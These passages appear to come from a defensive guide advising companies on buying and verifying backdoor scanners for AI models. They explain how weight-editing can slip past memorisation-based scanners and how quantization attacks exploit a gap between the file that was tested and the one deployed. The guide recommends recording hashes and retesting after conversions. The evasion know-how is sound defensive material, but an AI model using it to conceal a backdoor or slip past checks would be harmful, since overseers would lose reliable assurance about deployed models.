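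How well real scanners work depends on how the backdoor was inserted. The scanner described in AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their training data. Editing the weights directly requires no poisoned text, so the model may have nothing to memorise. That would explain why a similar test in *Weight-Space Backdoors* missed a backdoor inserted this way.

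A buyer should be wary if the seller reports a single detection rate without describing the attacker, if every test model came from the same attack, or if nobody tested an attacker who knew about the defence. Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never run that last test. They also found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. The company should ask for a separate result for each kind of access listed in its table, and write "untested" where there isn't one.

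### Checking one file and deploying another

An engineer scans the full-precision weights, records a pass, and hands them to a colleague who quantizes them and serves the result. The pass applies to the full-precision file, but staff will use only the quantized one. Egashira and colleagues' quantization attacks exploit this gap.

The clearest symptom is that the hash in the test report doesn't match the file on the server. Another is that staff report odd behaviour that the testers can't reproduce, because the testers have a different template, precision or processor. Sometimes nobody can say which file the tests covered.

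To prevent this, the company should run its tests after all conversions are finished. The report should record the hash of the deployed file, the template, the system prompt, the versions of the serving software and the type of processor. If any of these changes, the old result no longer applies and the company should run the tests again.
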